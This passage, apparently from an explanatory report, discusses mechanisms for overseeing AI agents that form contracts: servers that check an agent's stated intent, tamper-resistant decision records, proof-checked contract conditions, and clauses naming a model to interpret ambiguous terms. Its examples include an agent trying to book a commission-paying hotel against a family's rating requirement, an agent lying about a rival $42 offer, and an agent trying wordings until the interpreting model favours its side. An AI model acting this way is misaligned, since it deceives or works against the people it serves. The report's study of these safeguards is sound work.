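*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a more general check of this kind. The agent must state what it intends to do in a fixed format, and a server compares this with facts the agent can't change. The server ignores the agent's free-text reasons. It let none of the actions through in 96 test cases with a clear contradiction, though the researchers wrote those cases themselves. The system's audit record leaves out raw prompts and reasoning traces, so it exposes fewer secrets.

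Such a check should also leave a reliable record. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) saves each decision before telling the agent whether it may act, and gives no approval if it can't save one. Shaw tested it with 155,946 requests while crashing, freezing or disconnecting parts of it, and every decision it returned was in the record. With a weaker database setting, the system lost seven decisions over five runs, but the hash chain still verified. Shaw detected the losses only because the requesting program kept its own list.

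The slowdown is tolerable for ordinary sales. On a laptop, the system could usually handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation. If each of the supplier's 5,000 orders needed 100 checks, the checks would take less than two and a half hours in total. The record lists what the system allowed, not what the agent then did, so a court would still need the signed order as proof that the agent gave the warranty.

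*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by turning the contract's terms into mathematical conditions. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects those conditions, and a program, which a third party can host, checks the proof. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the program blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The family can read a log of the actions but never sees the agent's reasoning and doesn't need to prove the agent's motive.

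The same system could hold the sensor buyer's payment until someone confirmed delivery. It would probably also have prevented the dispute in version one, since a program can't check a delivery date until the parties specify which quarter they mean. But someone has to write the conditions and connect them to trustworthy data. If the warehouse database wrongly lists 10,000 units, the program will accept a proof based on that number. It also wouldn't catch a lie about another customer offering $42 unless the parties had required evidence of rival offers.

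### Choosing a model to fill the gaps

For disputes about meaning, Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties name an AI model and a procedure for using it. If a term is missing or ambiguous, they first look to what that model infers from the rest of the contract. The court or arbitrator then has a source of meaning that doesn't depend on either agent's private reasoning. The procedure is also cheap and reveals no trade secrets, because the model needs only the contract.

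Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that some courts might not accept a clause that tells them how to interpret a contract. They compare such a clause to terms that adopt an outside standard, which courts generally respect. For example, derivatives contracts use an industry body's definitions, and one company's contract gives undefined words their Merriam-Webster dictionary meaning.

Models change quickly, so the clause needs to say whether it means the version available at signing or the one current when the dispute arises. Arbel and Hoffman would assume the current version unless the contract says otherwise. That keeps the clause usable after the provider withdraws the old model, but the parties could get a different answer from the one they expected. Specifying the version available at signing avoids this only if someone can still run it.

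Asking several models protects against error less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Arbel and Hoffman's larger test, a panel of models that needed a strict majority gave no answer for eight of the 119 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman recommend a rule for ties and closer scrutiny by the court when the models disagree.

The clause may be most useful before anyone signs. In version one, the buyer's agent could ask the chosen model what "end of quarter" means in the draft order. If the model answered 31 December, the agent could ask for 31 October instead. A supplier's agent could also try different wordings until the model gave an answer that favoured the supplier, so each side should run its own test on the final text. A buyer that saw the answer and signed anyway might have accepted it, or might have kept quiet because objecting could end the deal. Arbel and Hoffman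 think courts may need to distinguish the two, which could bring back some of the discovery that the clause was meant to avoid. The clause wouldn't help in version two, because the wording of an order doesn't show how many sensors are in a warehouse.
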